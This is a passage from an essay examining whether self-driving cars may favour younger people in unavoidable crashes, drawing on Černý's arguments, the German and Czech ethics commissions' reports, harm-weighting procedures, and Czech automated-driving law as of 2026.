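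Deriving a programming rule from these numbers requires at least one more premise, namely that when a car must kill one of two people, it should choose the death that is less bad for the person who dies. Many people will accept this for the child and the woman. But a car that simply added up lost years would make choices that few of them would accept. It would kill eight 80-year-old women to save the child, because together they would lose only 64 years, and it would spare the women only if there were at least nine of them.

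In real collisions, outcomes are uncertain. Suppose swerving left has a 10 per cent chance of killing the child and swerving right has an 80 per cent chance of killing the woman. The expected loss is 7 years of life on the left and 6.4 on the right. A car that minimizes this loss would turn right and very probably kill the woman, even though turning left would probably kill nobody.

Černý avoids both results in the cases he discusses. His two patients have the same prognosis, and he lists maximising the number of lives saved among the principles for allocating ventilators. Age decides between patients when those principles leave the choice open. The car in the Oxford chapter's abstract likewise faces one death on either side. The rule that best fits his texts is therefore that the car first minimises expected deaths and considers age only when the options are equal. Age would probably decide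 very few cases under this rule, because two trajectories will seldom carry the same risk of death. Programmers would have to decide how close two risks must be to count as equal, and the wider they make that margin, the more extra risk they impose on older people.

### Is it permissible?

Sparing the child may be wrong even if it is not direct discrimination. Černý observes that someone who treats everybody immorally does not discriminate against anyone. He also concedes that a definition drawn from typical cases may capture only the central meaning of "discrimination" and miss less typical forms. A car that selects the older of two victims is very unlike a typical case such as a racist employer, so his definition may be least reliable in the case he needs it for.

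A further difficulty with the ventilator comparison is that a doctor who gives the last ventilator to the younger patient fails to save the older one, while a car that swerves into an elderly woman kills her. Černý holds that doctors must not intentionally harm patients, even in a pandemic. But this matters less in the magazine's example, because the woman is already in the car's path. The car will hit both her and the child unless it turns, so turning away from the child saves one of them. If she were standing on the pavement, swerving towards her would put her in danger. The last part of rule 9 might forbid that whatever her age, and Černý's argument about discrimination gives no reason to allow it.

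Defenders of rule 9 can also appeal to equal dignity. The commission calls each individual "sacrosanct", and the woman's eight years are all she has left. Černý can reply that he compares how much two people would lose, not how much they are worth. A doctor who treats the worse injury first does not think less of the other patient. This is a fair answer to the charge that he values the woman less, but it doesn't show that she has a weaker claim to be spared. The Croatian philosopher Tomislav Bracanović doubts that any rule will satisfy everyone. He thinks that merely counting lives is unjust because it ignores important differences between passengers and pedestrians, but he also rejects the idea that cars should consider people's qualities.

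A stronger reply begins with the commission's own test, that programming must lower everyone's risk equally. A rule that favours the young seems to fail this test, but in the 2021 article Černý defends a theory by the American ethicist Norman Daniels that suggests how it could pass. A hospital that gives an expensive treatment to a man of 40 ahead of a man of 80 seems to discriminate if we look only at the present. But the older man had the same priority when he was 40, and the younger man will lose it as he ages, so they have equal claims over their whole lives. Daniels adds that a sensible person who had to spread a limited amount of care over his own life would put most of it into the earlier years.

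Černý applies this only to health care, but it carries over to cars fairly well. Under a child-first rule, everyone except the first generation would have extra protection when young and less when old. People who are already 80 when the cars arrive would have less protection without having had the extra protection as children. Unlike older patients, they would not have benefited earlier from the same system.

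Indirect discrimination is harder to dismiss, and the abstract's conclusion covers only direct discrimination. A rule discriminates indirectly when it mentions no protected group but still puts one at a disadvantage without adequate justification. Černý answers the charge of direct discrimination by saying that the real criterion is the badness of death, but a rule based on that criterion could still discriminate indirectly. The legal scholar Hin-Yan Liu also warns that a crash rule repeated across whole fleets can become structural discrimination against a category of people, even if each decision seems defensible alone. Černý expressed the same worry in 2018 with the word "systematically".

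The best answer is that an unequal burden is not always unjust. A car programmed only to minimise deaths will tend to steer towards sturdy adults, because frail people are more likely to die when hit, but few would call this discrimination. Minimising deaths is a legitimate aim, and the car has no less harmful way to achieve it. The deprivation account leaves open the moral question of whether preventing the greater loss is also a legitimate aim. If the rule made older pedestrians afraid to cross the road, that would also count against it.

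A car can also misjudge who would lose more by dying, because even if its sensors learn to recognise age, a correct age is only a rough guide to how long someone will live. Černý's examples have wide age gaps, 20 against 70 and 40 against 80, so the guess is usually safe. It would be much less safe for people of 45 and 55. A car could therefore use age only when the gap is wide and its age estimates are likely to be right. As long as age only breaks ties, a wrong guess changes who dies but not how many. If the car guessed no better than chance, it would do as well as the lottery that Černý rejects, but its makers would have given up the simplicity of equal treatment without any benefit.

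The most serious problem, I think many readers will feel, is where the argument stops.

If age matters only because it indicates how much a person would lose, every other indicator should matter too. Women live longer than men on average, and some illnesses and disabilities shorten life. Rule 9 lists age, gender, and physical or mental constitution together, and the deprivation account gives no reason to remove only age. Disabled people have particular cause for concern. In a brief for an American disability rights organisation, Ian Moura warns that self-driving cars may build in existing prejudice and considers bias in how the cars detect pedestrians.

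One reply is that a car cannot detect most illnesses, but the problem will arise once it can. Another is that a disabled person's life may be just as good as anyone else's. That is true, and it rules out giving each year of a disabled person's life less weight, but it does not help someone whose condition leaves them fewer years to live.

Černý's 2021 article contains a better reply, in a second argument that he takes from the bioethicist Julian Savulescu and colleagues. The older patient has already had a long stretch of life, and fairness requires giving the younger one a chance to reach a similar age. This argument counts the years behind a person, while the deprivation account counts the years ahead. They agree about the healthy child and the woman of 80, but not about everyone:

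| Choice between | Deprivation account | Fairness |
|---|---|---|
| Child of 8 with 70 years ahead; woman of 80 with 8 | Spare the child | Spare the child |
| Child of 8 with 2 years ahead; woman of 80 with 8 | Spare the woman | Spare the child |
| Two children of 8, one with 70 years ahead and one with 30 because of a disability | Spare the first child | No preference |
| Man of 80 with 7 years ahead; woman of 80 with 9 | Spare the woman | No preference |

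Rule 9 allows no preference based on personal features in any of the four rows. The fairness argument allows a preference based only on age, so it doesn't extend to health, disability or sex. Černý presents the two arguments side by side for ventilators, but the abstract of the Oxford chapter mentions only the deprivation account. If he based the rule for cars on fairness instead, he could keep age and leave out health, but he would have to explain why a car should spare a dying child with two years left rather than a woman with eight.

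## Can a car's crash decisions be fixed in advance?

On the best reading of Černý's texts, a rule about age would matter only if a car had compared the harm on each side and found it equal. Someone must first decide how the car compares harms. The Karel Čapek Centre, which Černý co-founded, describes one method in *Etická pravidla regulace AI*, a proposal for regulating AI that probably dates from early 2019. The proposal is unsigned, so its views can't be attributed to Černý himself.

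### Adding up the harm

When a collision threatens, a car that follows the Centre's procedure takes five steps:

1. It lists the manoeuvres open to it, such as turning left, turning right, carrying on, or braking hard in a straight line.
2. It predicts the consequences of each.
3. It estimates the total harm that those consequences would involve.
4. It selects the manoeuvre with the lowest total.
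5. It carries that manoeuvre out.

The Centre divides harm into damage to property, health and life, and says the software needs a way to compare harms both within and across these categories. Otherwise the third step gives no total when one manoeuvre might kill someone and another might break several people's legs.

An example with invented numbers shows how much depends on the comparison. Going left carries a 10 per cent risk of killing one person. Going right carries a 90 per cent risk of seriously injuring each of two people. If a death counts as 100 and a serious injury as 5, left scores 0.1 × 100 = 10 and right scores 2 × 0.9 × 5 = 9, so the car goes right. If a serious injury counts as 10, right scores 18 and the car goes left. The choice reverses at the point where one death is as bad as eighteen serious injuries. Two simpler rules, which need no weights at all, also disagree:

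| Rule | Left | Right | The car goes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least weighted harm, serious injury = 5 | 10 | 9 | Right |
| Least weighted harm, serious injury = 10 | 10 | 18 | Left |
| Fewest expected deaths | 0.1 | 0 | Right |
| Fewest people expected to be hurt or killed | 0.1 | 1.8 | Left |

All four could be described as "minimising harm". Transport ministries already use such weights to decide whether a safer junction is worth its price, so a scale is less strange than it sounds. But improving a junction makes nobody less safe, whereas the car shifts danger from one person to another.

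Choosing between people and property is easier. *Annex 1 to the Report of the Ethics Committee* (2021), the English version of the report by the Czech Ministry of Transport's ethics committee, includes the principle that human life and health are always worth more than material damage. A car should therefore hit a parked van rather than a pedestrian. But the principle compares outcomes, and a car has to act on risks. Taken literally, the principle would require a car to wreck a row of parked vehicles to spare someone a one-in-a-million chance of a bruise. It also doesn't help with the choice between left and right above, where only people are at risk.

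The Centre recognises that the weights are a problem. It rejects consequentialism as a general basis for regulating AI, because people disagree about what counts as a benefit and machines can't readily measure it. It still expects harm minimisation to be used in self-driving cars, probably within limits, because a car has only a few options and its aim can be as narrow as doing the least damage. Using a single rule also avoids conflicts between rules. The Centre contrasts this with a medical robot that must relieve suffering, respect the patient's wishes and never kill, since those rules conflict when a patient in unbearable pain keeps asking to die.

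Yet the Centre predicts that the eventual solution for cars will combine consequences with duties derived from five principles (doing good, avoiding harm, respecting autonomy, fairness and transparency). That brings back the robot's difficulty, and the Centre doesn't explain how the two parts would fit together. One obvious way is to let duties rule out some manoeuvres and then choose the least harmful of the rest. Suppose the two people on the right are standing on the pavement and the car has a duty never to drive at people there. If that duty is absolute, the car must go left, even when the person there would almost certainly die and the two on the pavement would only be bruised. Few people would accept that, so designers would need another weight to set how much extra harm justifies breaking the duty.

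### What the two commissions decided

In Rule 8 of its 2017 report, the German ethics commission argued that engineers can't clearly standardise genuine dilemmas, such as a choice between one human life and another, or program a response to them that is beyond ethical question. These dilemmas depend on the actual situation, including the unpredictable behaviour of the people in it. The commission also doubted that lawyers or programmers could readily turn court verdicts on such cases into general instructions in advance. A driver who kills one person to save several acts unlawfully but may not be to blame, and a court decides this afterwards, knowing the circumstances.

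This is right but incomplete. Excusing an act is different from ordering it, but the car will do something in any case. Software that always brakes in its own lane also follows a decision that somebody made in advance, and two people may die in that lane when a swerve would have killed one. Few rules of any kind would be "beyond ethical question." Rule 8 may not even cover the example above, which sets a possible death against likely injuries. The more practical part of the rule is its request for an independent public agency to study accidents involving automated vehicles and draw lessons from them, since rules that people can correct need not be perfect at the start.

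In 2020 the Czech Ministry of Transport listed the behaviour of artificial intelligence in accidents among the main subjects for its ethics commission (Etická komise Ministerstva dopravy). But the commission's 2021 report gives collision dilemmas only a few sentences. The report is based on seven principles: non-maleficence, beneficence, dignity, autonomy, justice, inclusiveness and responsibility. This approach, known as principlism, comes from medical ethics, where people who couldn't agree on a general theory could often agree on principles for their field.

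The seven principles don't settle whether a car should go left or right. The first forbids *intentional* harm, and swerving to avoid somebody arguably involves no intent to harm, for the reasons Černý gives in defending double effect. Beneficence favours the smaller harm but doesn't define which harm is smaller. The commission accepts that principles can conflict and that somebody will have to work out how to balance them. It gives all its recommendations equal weight, wants people to settle each conflict in context, and says the recommendations can't be applied mechanically.

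That is sensible advice for a ministry drafting a law, but it is hard to follow in a car, which can only apply what its makers have given it. People have to deliberate carefully beforehand, when they can only imagine the context, and reach a conclusion that software can use.

The commission's reticence is rather awkward given how it describes the Czech public. Drawing on Dutch comparisons of national values, it writes that Czechs care more about security and clear rules than about the joy of innovation, and infers that an easily understood hierarchy of procedures would build trust even if it didn't work perfectly. Yet for collisions, the only priority it sets is people before property. It holds that these dilemmas usually have no clearly acceptable solution, and leaves them to reflective equilibrium.

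The commission also criticises similar documents from abroad, which it says often start from thought experiments and statements about an ideal world and often go no further. The Czech report is supposed to be more realistic because lawyers and engineers helped to write it. The commission doesn't say which documents it means. If it meant the German rules, the criticism is unfair, since the German commission warns in rule 8 against treating such dilemmas as solved, a position very close to the Czech one.

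The Czech transport ministry (Ministerstvo dopravy) seems more confident than the commission that advises it. In the ministry's questionnaire, the comment in favour of minimising harm cites the commission's third ethical recommendation. That recommendation concerns public health and contains no rule about minimising harm. In it, the commission says that collision dilemmas mostly have no clear solution.

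The ministry also chose an easy case, in which the car must hit either two pedestrians or one. If each pedestrian would suffer the same harm, hitting two is worse than hitting one, however harm is weighted. The case becomes difficult if the car would hit the two at walking pace and the one at 60 kilometres an hour.

### Big mobility

The commission complains that people argue about whether a car should spare a pensioner or a mother with a pram, when the technology is changing so quickly that only more basic principles are likely to last. It would rather discuss "big mobility", an idea it credits to A. Townsend and traces back to Ebenezer Howard's garden cities of around 1900. On this view, self-driving cars are one part of a wider problem of transport, town planning and the good life, and a city should first ask whether it needs them. Better access to local services might help people more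 than faster cars. The commission recommends starting with farm machinery and freight, where it expects the greatest benefits and the least disruption.

Where a car drives determines what it can hit. According to the commission's technical chapter, operators can keep cars out of complicated situations by restricting them to known routes, low speeds or certain hours. One example is a campus where autonomous buses run at set times and other vehicles stay away until they have finished. A slow bus can nearly always stop in time, so it will seldom have to choose whom to hit.

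The same reasoning could be used to justify a ban on cycling. The commission imagines that cyclists might prove too unpredictable for the software, and that manufacturers might then lobby for such a ban, which would also make traffic simpler and dilemmas rarer. The commission rejects it as a breach of justice and inclusiveness. Its principles do settle that planners may restrict the cars for safety but shouldn't remove other road users to make way for cars. Big mobility can therefore reduce the number of unavoidable collisions a good deal, but it doesn't help programmers decide what a car should do in the ones that remain.

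### Can engineers carry out the rule?

One doubt is whether a car can perceive traffic accurately enough to apply even a perfect set of weights. According to the commission's technical chapter, a self-driving car misjudges traffic either because it has too little information or because it evaluates the information wrongly. In the example above, with a serious injury at 5, the car goes right because going left scores 10. If it estimates the risk of death on the left at 8 per cent instead of 10, going left scores 8 and the car goes left. It is hard to believe that any car could estimate such a risk to within two percentage points in the last second before a crash.

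A defender of the procedure can reasonably reply that when two scores are that close, choosing the wrong one makes little difference by the procedure's own measure. Large errors, such as failing to see a person at all, are more worrying, and they raise a separate ethical question. Geoff Keeling's chapter in the Oxford volume is about the ethics of classification, meaning how a car sorts the things around it into kinds. Suppose a car treats a shape as a person whenever the estimated probability is at least 5 per cent. It will brake hard for shadows, and other drivers may run into the back of it. With a threshold of 95 per cent, it will hit people. Developers have to choose the threshold, and so distribute harm, long before any particular crash.

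Another doubt is who, if anyone, writes the rules. The commission distinguishes software that always decides by prescribed rules from a neural network, which learns from examples. A network can handle many more situations, but "its decision is not precisely preset". Jeff Behrends and John Basl pressed this point in their 2020 article and contributed a chapter on trolley cases and machine learning to the Oxford volume. Engineers cannot directly set a trained network to count a death as 100.

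Cars have moved further in this direction since the commission reported. Tesla now trains a network to turn camera images directly into steering and braking. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in the United States, also relies on a large learned model, but in December 2025 it described a separate layer of software that checks the model's proposed paths before the car follows them. This kind of check is better suited to enforcing a duty, such as not mounting a pavement with people on it, than to ranking every possible combination of injuries.

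Developers could use weights in a learned system in two other ways. They could use them as penalties during training, so that a simulated death carries twenty times the penalty of a simulated serious injury. Or they could leave the training unchanged, put the finished car through thousands of simulated collisions, and compare its choices with the ones the procedure recommends. Either way, they would be setting a tendency, and nobody could guarantee what the car would do in a given crash. Behrends and Basl's warning about side effects on the rest of the car's driving also applies, because a car that learns to almost always put avoiding pedestrians first might brake so often that it causes other accidents.

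The objection I find most persuasive is that the focus on crashes is too narrow. Nicholas Evans's chapter in the Oxford volume treats the whole subject as a question of how to distribute risk. Suppose a car is overtaking a cyclist with a lorry on its other side, and moving 20 centimetres away from the lorry raises the chance of hitting the cyclist from one in a million to two in a million (these numbers are also invented). The difference is negligible for a single driver, but a fleet that overtakes this way 50 million times a year would hit about 50 more cyclists.

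The fleet's makers have fixed that decision in advance, whether or not they noticed. The German commission's reasons for caution are much weaker here, since nobody is judging a unique emergency. Engineers can measure how often collisions happen, publish the figures and change the distance. The Centre's procedure works better on such choices than on the dramatic ones it was devised for, although the lowest total could still come from putting most of the risk on cyclists to make passengers safer. Somebody then has to ask whether that distribution is fair. The Czech commission's principle of justice at least raises that question, since it calls for a fair sharing of benefits and burdens.

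### Czech roads in 2026

Since 1 January 2026, an amendment to Czech law has allowed some cars to drive themselves within narrow limits. Engineers grade automation from level 0, where the driver does everything, to level 5, where the car can drive anywhere alone. The amendment covers level 3, at which the car drives under certain conditions but may prompt the driver to take over. According to *Autonomní mobilita optikou české legislativy* (2026), an article by two lawyers on epravo.cz, the person in the driver's seat is not responsible for obeying traffic rules while the system is handling them, but must stay ready to take over and do so without delay when prompted.

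Ministerstvo dopravy explains in its *FAQ k automní mobilitě* that Level 3 systems may operate only on roads that have no pedestrians or cyclists and that physically separate the two directions of traffic. A Czech car in this mode should therefore hardly ever face the questionnaire's choice between two pedestrians and one. For now, regulators have avoided the dilemma as the commission's engineers suggested, by keeping cars out of the places where it arises.

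The same document describes a decision that engineers have fixed in advance. If the driver faints or ignores a request to take over, the car performs a "minimal-risk manoeuvre". It stops where the risk is lowest, and may change lanes to get there if this doesn't endanger or excessively hinder other road users. If it can't do that, it stops where it is, even in the left-hand lane of a motorway. The ministry considers this safer than letting an unsupervised car continue at full speed. The car minimises risk within the limits of a duty to others, roughly the combination the Centre predicted. However, the manoeuvre doesn't require anyone to choose a victim, so it shows only that the combination can work in an easier case.

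Since September 2026, Tesla owners have also been able to switch on the company's FSD Supervised system in Czechia, according to Domácí Politika's *Bednárik otevřel českým silnicím Teslu s asistentem FSD* (2026). The ministry approved the system after the Dutch regulator gave provisional approval in April, as the TASR agency reported in Teraz.sk's *Česko schválilo premávku samoriadených áut Tesla pod dohľadom vodiča* (2026). Drivers must supervise the system constantly and remain responsible for the journey, so the law treats them as making the decisions. In the last half-second before a collision this is largely untrue, because the software may have started to swerve before the driver has understood what is happening. The Czech commission warned in 2021 that people who merely watch a system are more likely to intervene wrongly when it fails.

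After a crash, investigators may find it hard to learn why a car acted as it did. The lawyers writing for epravo.cz explain that one recorder stores data about the crash and another logs whether the automated system was active. If a driver withholds the second recorder's data from the police, the law presumes that he was driving. Neither recorder is designed to show which manoeuvres the software considered and rejected. The Karel Čapek Centre had wanted AI systems to store their decisions and how they reached them, so that people could find and correct mistakes. Without such records, it would be difficult to learn from accidents as the German commission hoped.

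The ministry has promised that it will be able to permit level 4 cars, which need no driver within a defined area, around the end of 2027, according to Domácí Politika's *Level 4 zůstane v Česku bez pravidel až do roku 2027* (2026). The article draws on material from the opposition party ODS, which thinks this is too late because Waymo plans to open a driverless taxi service in Munich around the same time. The ministry's own timetable, in Ministerstvo dopravy's *Plnění a aktualizace Plánu autonomní mobility do roku 2025*, sets a 2026 deadline for the groundwork on a new law.

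The commission has kept working, mostly on other matters. The ministry's progress report lists a 2023 legal and ethical analysis of data, liability and privacy, a brochure for users and a handbook for officials, but mentions no rule for collisions. In June 2025 the commission marked its fifth anniversary with a conference in Prague. The programme, *Autonomní doprava v mezioborové perspektivě* (2025), lists Černý's talk as "Vize velké mobility a etika periferie zájmu" (The vision of big mobility and the ethics of the periphery of interest). No text of the talk seems to be public, so it is unclear what he meant by the periphery, or whether he still thinks collision dilemmas deserve the attention he gave them in 2022.

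In Centrum dopravního výzkumu's *Etická komise Ministerstva dopravy pro autonomní vozidla oslavila pět let úspěšné činnosti* (2025), Pavel Řezáč, vice-chairman of the Ministry of Transport's ethics commission, named possible subjects for the coming years, including how people and autonomous delivery vehicles interact and the ethics of introducing level 3 and 4 automation. The commission will find it harder to avoid the subject of collisions at level 4, because these cars may drive among pedestrians with nobody on board to take over.
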